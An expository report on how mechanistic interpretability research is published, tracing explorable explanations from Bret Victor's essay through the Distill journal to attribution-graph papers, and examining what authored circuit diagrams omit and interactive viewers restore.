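# Explorable explanations and authored static figures in interpretability publishing

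## What are explorable explanations, authored figures and circuit findings?

An explorable explanation is a text with working models or graphics that readers can change to test ideas for themselves. An authored figure is a picture whose content, grouping, labels and layout the authors chose, and readers don't have to interact with it to understand it. Both ideas matter in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe in human terms what happens inside a neural network. Researchers in this field often publish a diagram of a few labelled boxes and arrows and, on the same web page, an interactive viewer where readers can inspect the much larger graph the researchers computed. The diagram and the viewer both depict a circuit, which is a set of components and connections in the network that carry out part of its computation.

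Explorable explanations came out of education, journalism and software design, and people in those fields still disagree about what counts as one.

### Victor's essay and the name

Most definitions of explorable explanations go back to the designer Bret Victor's essay *Explorable Explanations* (2011). Victor complains that a book or website displays only the author's argument, so a reader who doubts an assumption cannot try a different one. The doubt stays vague and private, and the reader ends up blindly trusting or distrusting the author. Victor wanted text to become "an environment to think in" and proposed three devices to make this possible.

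Victor called one kind of explorable explanation a reactive document, which is prose with a small model built into it. The simplest example is in the *Getting Started* guide for Tangle, the programming library he released for writing such documents. The guide begins with a sentence about someone who eats 3 cookies and so consumes 150 calories, 7% of the recommended daily amount. In the reactive version, the reader can change the 3, and the other numbers update because the page counts 50 calories per cookie. Victor's fuller example dealt with Proposition 21, a Californian proposal to add $18 to the yearly car registration charge and spend the money on state parks. Readers could change the charge, the share of people paying it and the price of admission, and the paragraph would update to show the new budget, the change in attendance and whether the parks could stay open. Victor remarked that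 the proposal's backers surely had a spreadsheet that did the same calculations, but that nobody can read a spreadsheet as an explanation.

An explorable example lets the reader change the settings of an abstract system and see the results, as a reactive document does for a policy. Victor took a textbook passage that uses equations and a couple of sample curves to explain a digital audio filter with two settings, cutoff frequency and resonance. On Victor's page, the curves redraw as the reader changes the settings. A reader who experiments for a while finds that the textbook's formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation, good at high resonance and less accurate elsewhere, which the passage did not mention.

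The remaining device, contextual information, is for texts that have no underlying model. The reader selects a phrase and gets related material without leaving the page. Victor tried it on an advocacy text's claim that California led the United States in wind capacity, and the lookup showed that Texas and Iowa had since moved ahead.

Bret Victor thought the author of an explorable explanation should still guide the reader, and that interactivity was not the main point. Readers can follow his filter page without touching anything. He criticized widgets that leave people to work things out for themselves.

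The phrase is older. Brusilovsky used it in *Explanatory Visualization in an Educational Programming Environment* (1994) for notes attached to example programs in teaching software. Students clicked on a note to read how the example applied a general programming principle, but the notes contained no model for them to alter.

The "active essay" is closer to Victor's idea. According to Lively Kernel's notes on *Active Essays on the Web* (2009), Yamamiya, Warth and Kaehler credit the term to the computer scientist Alan Kay and use it for a written essay mixed with a computer program. In his talk notes at Red Blob Games, Amit Patel, who makes interactive tutorials for game programmers, quotes a fuller definition from Kay's team, in which the essay, fragments of program code and the running simulations all belong to one narrative. Kay's readers could therefore see the program as well as its output.

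After 2011 the name spread and its meaning loosened. *Explorable Explanations* (Case, 2014) describes a workshop of about twenty people that ended with four candidate names, including "active essays", and no agreement. By 2017 Nicky Case's definition, as Patel quotes it, required only that a piece teach something and be more interactive than a quiz with one right answer. *Data Theater*, by Lau and Guo, describes explorables as a way for readers to learn concepts by interacting with live visualizations. Victor was unhappy with the looser meaning. In a postscript of February 2024 he wrote that people now seemed to use the term for "any article with interactive pictures", although he recommended several of those articles, including the ones in Distill, a web journal about machine learning. He had meant an argument whose facts, assumptions and calculations the reader can see and edit. The author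 tries to convince the reader, who responds by modifying the model.

The two senses differ enough to need separate terms. This report uses "interactive article" for any mostly linear web text with interactive graphics. An explorable explanation is an interactive article that lets readers change something and see what happens.

### What a circuit finding consists of

Suppose someone gives a language model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model continues with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

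A language model's output alone does not show how the model produced it, and the raw numbers inside the network are hard to read. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes large arrays of numbers from layer to layer before it produces the next token. Most of the network's basic units, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, or to promote one kind of output, such as the name of a capital.

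To get features, the researchers build a replacement model, a more interpretable stand-in for the original. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by the same group (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The researchers trained an additional network to imitate the layers of the model that process information at each token, allowing only a few of the network's features to be active at a time. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the largest version matched the original's most likely next token on half of a varied set of prompts. For any single prompt, the researchers correct the remaining errors by adding correction terms, called error nodes, and by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

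A replacement model can reproduce the original model's behaviour and still work differently inside. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this on a toy logical task whose true circuit the researchers knew in advance. Their replacement model matched the behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, hiding the intermediate steps. The post adds only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in real language models, but it bears directly on findings like the one about Dallas, where the question is how many steps the model takes.

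From the replacement model the researchers compute an attribution graph. This is a graph for one prompt whose nodes are mainly features and whose edges estimate how much each node contributes to the next. The other nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, the edge has the value

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

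where *a*(*s*) is how active the source is on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection between the two. With invented numbers, a source with activity 2 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 1 to the target. Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up: the sum of all the edges arriving at a feature is its total input, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold. A negative edge means that the source holds the target back.

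In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer Austin. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both suspected explanations are partly right.

This remains a hypothesis about the stand-in until someone tests it on the original model with an intervention, an experiment that suppresses or activates features to see whether the graph's predictions hold. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated a set of California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for the intermediate step, and the graph alone could not have provided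 evidence of this kind.

This kind of graph covers only one prompt. In a later report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Researchers have to compare many prompts to claim they have found a general circuit.

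### Why such a finding is hard to draw

Even a pruned circuit graph is often too large to print legibly in full. Ameisen and colleagues count roughly a hundred active features at each token, and the edges between them can number in the millions even when the prompt is short. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

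A smaller graph would still be hard to read, because the features at its nodes start out as numbers in a list, without names. To name a feature, a researcher reads passages of text on which it is active, looks at which outputs it promotes, and writes a label that fits most of what turns up. Words sometimes convey this evidence poorly, and a plot is more useful to the reader than the label. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's response across two-digit addition problems. Diagonal stripes in a plot mean that the feature depends on the total, and a regular grid means that it depends on something like the last digits.

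The researchers also have to decide which features to group together. In another example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three separate features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers merge the three features into one box, called a supernode. Merging them might be wrong for a different question.

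Some of the computation is hard to show in the drawing. Error nodes carry part of the signal, but nobody can interpret them. Since the attention patterns are fixed in advance, the graph shows the information that moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. An accurate picture of a circuit has to be selective about what it includes and somehow indicate what the method missed.

### From a fixed picture to a model that readers can change

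Publishers can choose from several formats, which differ in how much the reader can do. The newspaper examples in the table come from *Narrative Visualization* (Segel and Heer, 2010), which surveys 58 visualizations, most of them from online journalism.

| Format | What the reader can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed picture | Look | A New York Times chart of the career home runs of the baseball players Barry Bonds, Babe Ruth and Hank Aaron, with a note where Bonds's total begins to climb faster |
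| Picture with hover details | Point at a part to learn more about it | The simplified acronym diagram by Ameisen and colleagues, where each box opens to show the features inside it |
| Scrolling or stepped graphic | Set the pace of a sequence that the author arranged | The New York Times slideshow "Budget Forecasts, Compared With Reality", which sets past American forecasts against actual surpluses and deficits |
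| Viewer of precomputed data | Choose what to inspect, select and group | The interactive attribution graph for the same acronym |
| Live model | Change an input or an assumption and get a new result | Victor's paragraph on Proposition 21 |

Real pages mix these forms. The budget slideshow shows extra figures when the reader points at the chart, and its last slide lets the reader see how the current forecast shifts under different economic assumptions. A viewer still differs from a live model because everything in it was prepared in advance. The reader can click on a node to see its connections and can gather nodes into new groups, but can't change the value of any edge. A reader of the Dallas graph can therefore see which features fed the Texas group, but not what the model would have output with that group switched off, because that requires running the model again.

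The interactive part of a circuit paper lets readers inspect the circuit. The interventions, which are the "what if" questions Victor wanted readers to ask, appear as finished results in a figure. Such a page is an explorable explanation by the loose definition but not by Victor's, under which it is an interactive article with a detailed appendix.

Readers can do more with tools outside the papers. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type in a prompt and generate a new attribution graph for a small open model. Visitors had made over 7,000 of them when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their report. The open-source package *circuit-tracer*, according to its PyPI page, displays graphs in the same interface as the original papers and also lets users set features to any value and watch the output change. A reader who installs it can repeat the Texas experiment on a model that the package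 supports, though not on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals are not public.

Patel notes that his tutorials let readers form hypotheses about the system he programmed, not about the topic in general, and this limit applies to any live model. Someone who drags the numbers in the Proposition 21 paragraph learns how Victor's model of park attendance behaves, but not whether Californians would behave that way. Circuit research has a similar limit because it uses a replacement model to explain the original model, which is why an intervention has to act on the original.

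Besides how much readers can do, presentations differ in who directs them. Segel and Heer describe a scale from author-driven to reader-driven. A purely author-driven presentation has a fixed order, a lot of explanatory text and no interactivity, as in a film. A purely reader-driven one has no set order, no commentary and free interaction, as in Tableau, a program for analysing data. They judge the author-driven approach best for telling a story or communicating efficiently, and the reader-driven approach suited to spotting patterns and forming hypotheses. Most of their examples fell in between, often with what they call a martini glass structure, in which free exploration follows a guided narrative. They based these judgements on an analysis of designs and did not test readers.

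The scale from author-driven to reader-driven does not follow the order of the table. The Proposition 21 paragraph contains a live model but is still strongly author-driven, because Victor wrote the sentences, picked the few numbers that change and worded the conclusion for each outcome. An attribution graph is close to the reader-driven end, even though its viewer changes nothing in the model, because it has hundreds of nodes and no prescribed path. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their interface takes time to learn and tell readers that they can follow the paper without it. The simplified diagram beside the graph is author-driven in nearly every respect, including the wording in its boxes.

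## How did interpretability research come to be published as interactive pages?

Circuit researchers adopted the practice of putting diagrams and viewers on the same page from Distill, a web journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. Its founding editors, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote, with Lindsey and others, the 2025 paper that contains the Dallas example.

### A journal for work that did not fit in a PDF

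Carter and Olah were working at Google Brain when they formally launched the journal *Distill* in March 2017, with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as partners. In a post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that machine learning had many journals and conferences, but none devoted to explanations and visualizations, and none that could publish interactive graphics. As a result, they wrote, such work did not count as "real academic contributions", and the people who made it got no academic support. They hoped that a journal would change this. According to Y Combinator's launch announcement, articles would appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get credit for them. The journal also offered $10,000 prizes and tools for making interactive articles.

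The example on Distill's home page was a diagram of a neural Turing machine, a type of network with a separate memory. Readers who moved the pointer over the diagram could see how the network's attention shifted across the values in its memory.

By August 2018, Distill had over a million readers, 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations per paper, according to its editors (2018). They calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because Distill had published only 12 papers. With so few, one or two popular articles could account for much of the average.

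The editors also thought that making an interactive diagram could teach its author something. Their main example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique for speeding up the training of neural networks. Goh had an informal understanding of the mathematics, and he found gaps in it when he turned it into a working diagram.

### What readers could do in the interpretability articles

Distill's best-known interpretability articles all examined the same image classification network, GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. The articles became increasingly interactive over about three years.

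Readers of *Feature Visualization* (2017) mostly looked at pictures. The researchers started with an image of random noise and adjusted it step by step until it strongly activated one part of the network, to show what that part responds to. The article showed selected examples, and an appendix had pictures for every channel (a detector that the network applies at every position in an image). Readers could use the appendix to look up channels the researchers had not selected.

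A picture could still mislead. One unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, until the researchers generated several different pictures for it and found that some showed no eyes. The unit was mostly responding to fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) let readers explore how a network classified a single image. It paired each active channel with a picture of what that channel responds to, so the network's response to a photograph of a Labrador retriever appeared as floppy ears, snouts and fur instead of numbered units. Readers could point at a position in the image to see which classes it supported, or click on a channel to see which earlier channels contributed to it and which later ones it supported. To estimate a neuron's effect on the output, the researchers multiplied its activation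 by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. The edges in the attribution graphs of 2025 are calculated in much the same way.

A single layer had hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, far too many to show, so the researchers used an algorithm to merge them into a few groups for each image. They warned that any grouping loses information, and that the best grouping for showing what the network detected may not be the best for showing what caused its answer. Researchers who merge features into supernodes today face the same choice.

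In a blog post with the same title as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced that readers could also reproduce the article's visualizations in notebooks, which are web pages containing code that runs at the click of a button. This was a step towards the live models that Victor had wanted, since anyone who could program could change the code and get a new result. The Distill editors counted only about 6,000 people who had opened a notebook by August 2018, roughly 3% of those who had viewed the articles that linked to one.

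*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used a million photographs instead of one. The researchers recorded the network's activity at one random position in each photograph and arranged the results on a map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map and generated a picture of the average activity in each cell. The article has the martini glass structure that Segel and Heer described. It first takes readers on a tour of the map, from animal heads through fur, legs and sandy ground to open water, then lets them browse other layers and pick a class to see which parts of the map support it.

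The article also compares how the network recognises a fireboat and a streetcar. Windows, cranes and water together indicate a fireboat, but windows alone point more strongly to a streetcar. The researchers were unusually frank that they had cherry-picked the close-ups for brevity, and they directed readers to an "explorable playground" further down the page for the rest. Circuit papers now do much the same, with authors choosing what goes into the figure and readers able to look through what was left out. In the atlas, readers could still see only averages of the activity that the researchers had sampled.

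The Circuits thread, which started in March 2020, was a series of short articles about individual circuits or small families of features. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to consider studying them one at a time. Distill's page for the thread describes its contents as early-stage, exploratory research. Outside experts contributed critical commentary, and anyone could join the discussion in a chat channel. The editors said the format might turn out to be great or terrible.

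*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that the connections between them form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. All six authors, including Olah and Carter, were at OpenAI by then. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For one, they set all the connection strengths by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and the result behaved much like the original. The essay also linked neurons to individual pages in an online "weight explorer", so readers could see more than the few connections shown in its figures.

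### Was Distill independent?

Distill's founders called it an independent organization, but Kent Anderson questioned this in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), published on The Scholarly Kitchen, the blog about academic publishing that he founded. He counted 26 authors across ten articles, counting people again for each article they wrote. Of these, 21 worked for Google and twelve were Distill editors (Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once). Google also owned the journal's web address, and Anderson could find no record of Distill as a separate legal entity. He wrote to the editors and an adviser but received no reply.

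Anderson found some of the journal interesting, especially its peer review on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But he thought a journal has to be independent of the people whose work it judges, and he advised the editors to separate Distill from Google and add an editorial board. When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals too, he replied that those companies had put their names on them. He suspected that Google avoided doing so to escape a publisher's legal liabilities, but offered only circumstantial evidence.

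The Canadian writer Stephen Downes took Distill's side. He called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and said that Distill was already taken seriously, so traditional journals were the ones that needed to adapt. His argument does not answer the complaint about independence, though it may well be true.

The editors partly accepted the criticism. In their August 2018 update they wrote that few people did this kind of work and many of them knew each other, so the journal often had to bring in an outside editor to avoid a conflict of interest. They planned to recruit more editors. Three years later they were more defiant, and argued that articles by editors were one of the good things about Distill because each took immense effort and tried something new. They had still held back several such articles to avoid the appearance of favouritism. They suspected,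 from the size of the readership and informal comments, that for every critic there were many happy readers who stayed silent.

### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill's editors (2021) announced a hiatus of at least a year, and the journal has not reopened. They no longer believed that a journal would win academic credit for interactive work. In their experience, more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and journal publication did not make conservative ones take it more seriously. They had also come to think that the effort interactive articles take, and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they require, held authors back more than the lack of a venue did.

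The editors had tried to supply the missing skills themselves. They spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, helping the authors with diagrams, writing and presentation. In 2018 they had estimated that an article usually took up to 80 hours of their time. They were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and their help often came too late to change an article's foundations. An editor who had spent weeks supporting an author might then have to reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship. The editors considered this a healthy reward for the work, but a co-author can't also judge the article independently.

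Several of Distill's volunteers burned out. The editors blamed this partly on conflicting goals, since they wanted to mentor people but also had to reject them, and wanted to write articles while running an impartial journal. They also blamed their own standards, which they constantly felt they were failing to meet. As they tired, reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors were no longer sure the process was worth authors' time. They also worried that Distill's existence might be discouraging others from starting something better.

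Distill's editors suggested self-publication as the alternative for most papers. Authors who publish their own work can move quickly, choose any format and ignore a journal's scope. They can also ask colleagues for comments, which the editors found faster and more constructive than formal review. A journal gives authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, but the editors thought a separate website for each paper could do this too. The AI researcher David Ha had already published that way, using Distill's free page template.

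Peer review was harder to replace. The editors acknowledged that it can catch errors, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback and, when anonymous, make decisions fairer. They doubted that journals did any of this efficiently, and suggested concentrating review on controversial and important papers. When Distill organised discussions of such papers, reviewers had put in far more work than usual.

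The essay is a first-hand account and is not based on a survey of authors or universities. It is strong evidence of how much work the articles took, because the editors did much of that work, but weaker evidence about academic credit, on which they could report only their impressions. If the editors were right about the shortage of time and skills, interactive papers should come mainly from organisations that can pay people to make them.

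### The Transformer Circuits Thread

In December 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team began publishing on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It is named after the Distill thread and covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers explain there that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill and were now following Ha's example. One of their first releases was PySvelte, a tool for connecting research code to interactive web diagrams.

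The researchers needed a different kind of viewer for language models. A generated picture can show what a unit in an image classifier responds to, but the natural equivalent for a language model is a collection of text passages, which takes up much more room. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, described features in a very small transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by the same team in May 2024, described features in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Both came with feature browsers, in which readers could open a feature and check its label against passages that activated it. The browsers did not show how one feature led to another.

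The attribution-graph papers of March 2025 added those connections. Ameisen and colleagues had designed their viewer to help researchers find the key mechanisms in a graph, and they published it with the results. The neural Turing machine diagram in Distill, by contrast, explained something its creators already understood. Readers of the 2025 papers got a working research tool, which helps explain why it shows so much and takes time to learn.

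The Transformer Circuits Thread continued to combine viewers with authored figures in 2026. RSS Parrot's automated copy of the site's news feed lists four full papers between January and early July of that year, and at least three of them include both.

One of these papers, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about a viewer for studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Many of its figures are interactive. In one, readers can point at any word in a poem to see which earlier words a head attends to. At "gleam", for example, the head attends to the line break after "dream", because the two words rhyme. The researchers suggest guessing where the head attends for other words before checking. An authored diagram then reduces the mechanism to four features, and the full tables are in the viewer.

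The public version of HeadVis shows readers the researchers' results but leaves out two functions the researchers had, typing in new sentences and finding which heads connect a given pair of words. Luger and colleagues relied on both in their hardest case, a head that seemed to attend to the odd one out. When they typed in a sentence about Real Madrid, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for the club, and not to Modrić, who did. They then tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

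In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Readers click highlighted words in a transcript to see the description at that point. They first see short excerpts that the researchers selected and emphasised, and can then open longer walkthroughs. The longer versions are useful because the descriptions sometimes include false details, which a short excerpt can easily omit.

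The main test in that paper is still a fixed result, like the interventions in 2025. The researchers found a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and edited it to change the rabbit to a mouse. They converted the difference between the two descriptions back into numbers and added it to the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Readers can't repeat this on Claude, but they can generate descriptions for some open models on Neuronpedia.

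In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about a method that lists the words a model is disposed to say at each stage of its processing. The paper opens with simplified drawings of the experiments. It later includes a version of the viewer that the team used in its own research, loaded with a prompt that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". Readers can point at any token and layer to see the top-ranked word there, or select a word and follow its rank through the model. The viewer shows "halfway" and "done", although neither word is in the prompt or the answer. A separate viewer has more examples.

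The team also asked for outside criticism. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts the team invited to respond. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper, and they responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers in May and June, and the paper changed partly because of their questions. This resembles the informal review that Distill's editors had recommended. It improved the paper before publication, but the team chose its own reviewers, so Anderson's objection to Distill applies here too.

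The thread also publishes short notes on unfinished work. One, by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, comes with a request to treat the results like something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

### What other groups do

OpenAI has tended to publish the paper and the viewer separately. When it released 16 million features from GPT-4 in June 2024, it published the paper as a PDF, along with code and an interactive feature explorer. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the explorer was the most fun part of the release and used its "I'm feeling lucky" button to jump to random features. For a later paper on weight-sparse transformers, which have most of their connections set to zero to make their circuits easier to follow, OpenAI worked with Neuronpedia on a circuit viewer. Readers can browse that model's features on a separate Neuronpedia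 page, *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*.

In the first half of 2026, Neuronpedia also announced a collaboration with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's collection of interpretability tools for its open Gemma models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is closer to Anthropic's practice and publishes papers as web pages on its own site. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, tests the method of Ameisen and colleagues on a mechanism that Goodfire's researchers already understood.

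Academic groups can also use the shared site instead of building and hosting their own viewer. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a circuit tracer there for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Readers can select an attention node in its graphs and see which pairs of features made the model attend from one token to another, information that the 2025 graphs lacked.

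## What does the authored figure leave out, and what does the viewer put back?

The diagram that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas example has six boxes between the prompt and the answer: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph behind it probably started with more than two thousand nodes. An algorithm pruned that graph, and the researchers then sorted the nodes they considered important into groups and drew each group as a box. In the viewer, readers can open the boxes to see the individual nodes and follow connections that the diagram omits, but they can't see the pruned nodes because the viewer doesn't include them.

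### What the algorithm removes

Some simplification happens before there is a graph. Ameisen and colleagues designed their replacement model so that a feature in one layer can contribute to every later layer, which merges steps that the original model may carry out separately. Their example is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" on their small 18-layer model. When they used a replacement model with separate features for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The version they adopted collapsed this path into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the intermediate stages if the original model does pass the information along that way.

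The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, so by a rough calculation its graph would start with 2,350 features, which form about 2.8 million pairs. An edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one and never backwards through the text, but more than a million edges are still possible.

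To decide what to keep, the pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the model's output. It ignores whether an edge is positive or negative and rescales the edges arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them. If *A* is the table of rescaled edges, then *A*² covers the two-step paths, *A*³ the three-step paths and so on, and the total is

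*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature provides 60% of the input to a Texas feature, that the Texas feature provides 30% of the input to the output "Austin", and that the Dallas feature provides another 10% directly. The influence of the Dallas feature on the answer is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.28.

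The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. Among the edges into those nodes, it then keeps the ones that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the two thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to balance preserving the important paths against keeping the graph to a manageable size.

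Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They measure this with a completeness score, which is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes. Each node's input is weighted by the node's influence on the output, and after pruning the missing nodes count as errors too. A completeness of 0.8 means that the graph identifies the source of 80% of the input that matters for the answer. It is not the probability that the surviving nodes would produce "Austin" by themselves.

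For another invented acronym, the researchers published the same graph at four settings:

| Share of influence that the kept nodes cover | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from the first setting to the default removes about three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Pruning doesn't suddenly become harmful at any point in the table, so the choice of setting depends on how much a reader can take in. The losses are also hard to describe, because each feature receives many small inputs from other features, and pruning removes a large number that may matter only in combination.

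Lindsey and colleagues explain in an appendix that they pruned the graphs in their paper, including the Dallas graph, further to make them easier to explore. Before pruning, they tagged some nodes of interest so that the algorithm would keep them. They also merged the error nodes at each token into a single node. A reader who opens the viewer to see the full graph therefore sees a selection that the researchers helped choose.

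### How the researchers make the boxes

Lindsey and colleagues reduced hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges to six boxes by reading the text examples for individual features and judging which features had the same function in this prompt.

The "capital" box is the easiest to justify. It contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", one that also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, one that responds to words for "capital" in several languages, and a few others. These features would behave differently on other texts, but here they all seem to represent the idea of a capital.

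The "say Austin" box took more judgement. One of its features is active on passages about landmarks in central Texas, so someone who read only those passages might have put it in the "Texas" box. The researchers put it in "say Austin" because "Austin" is the output it promotes most strongly. The features in the "say a capital" box are grouped even more loosely. One promotes the names of US state capitals. Another promotes the capitals of countries, although it is most active on lists of American states and their capitals. A third promotes words that seem unrelated, but is often active just before the name of a country's capital.

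Each feature in the "Texas" box stands for a particular Texan context, and one responds to the state's law and government. The researchers thought the legal context was irrelevant to the question about Dallas, which seems right, though it might matter in a prompt about Texan courts.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar outputs or connections, depending on which similarity matters for the claim they are making. This is a little circular, since the claim helps determine the groups that then illustrate it. Lindsey and colleagues limited the problem by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the results of any intervention, so the experiments could have failed if they had grouped the wrong features.

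The researchers did not particularly want to do this by hand. They tried clustering features automatically, by what the features write into the model and by their connections in the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues report that no automated method could produce the range of groups they needed. They describe the manual work as laborious and likely to lose information. (Automated grouping has improved since, for example in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.)

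Features need to be grouped because the replacement model divides concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In their smallest replacement model for Haiku, one "during" feature was active on six of the prompts, but in the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. A diagram with a separate box for every feature would show distinctions that make no difference to the answer.

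A box can also contain features that fit its label poorly. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers' Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. They included it because it does respond to his name, and nothing in the prompt concerns synergy.

Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues labeled their addition features after reading text examples, then found numerous mistakes when they compared the labels with plots covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, they had labeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The labels in the Dallas diagram also rest on text examples, but they can't be checked this way because nobody can list every sentence about Texas.

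The researchers also choose which arrows to draw. For each feature in the receiving group, they add up the input from every feature in the sending group. They then average these totals, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own group, and draw an arrow where the result is strong. The caption explains this method but gives no cut-off for "strong", and the arrows have no numbers.

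### What the diagram leaves out

Most nodes in the pruned graph aren't in any of the six boxes. Many are what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring", meaning that they do something obvious that the model needs but that doesn't explain its answer. When the model adds numbers, for example, many features register only that the prompt is about numbers, and others make the model more likely to output some number. Leaving these out of a figure is sensible, as long as readers understand that the figure doesn't show the whole mechanism.

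One of the more interesting omissions from the Dallas diagram, where everything leads towards the answer, is a feature that makes the model less likely to say "Austin" in contexts where "Austin" is the likely next word. The researchers noticed it while studying the prompt, and they found a similar feature for "rabbit" in a poem. They suspect that such features regulate how confident the model is, but they are not sure what the features do or why they are so common.

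The caption under the diagram describes the route as Dallas → Texas → Austin. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is listed in the text below. The conclusion was that the model uses both routes, so someone who reads only the figure and its caption learns about only one of them.

The diagram has no error nodes either. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of about 22% in reproducing the outputs of the layers it replaces. In the viewer, diamonds mark where this error enters the graph, so readers can see how much of a feature's input remains unexplained.

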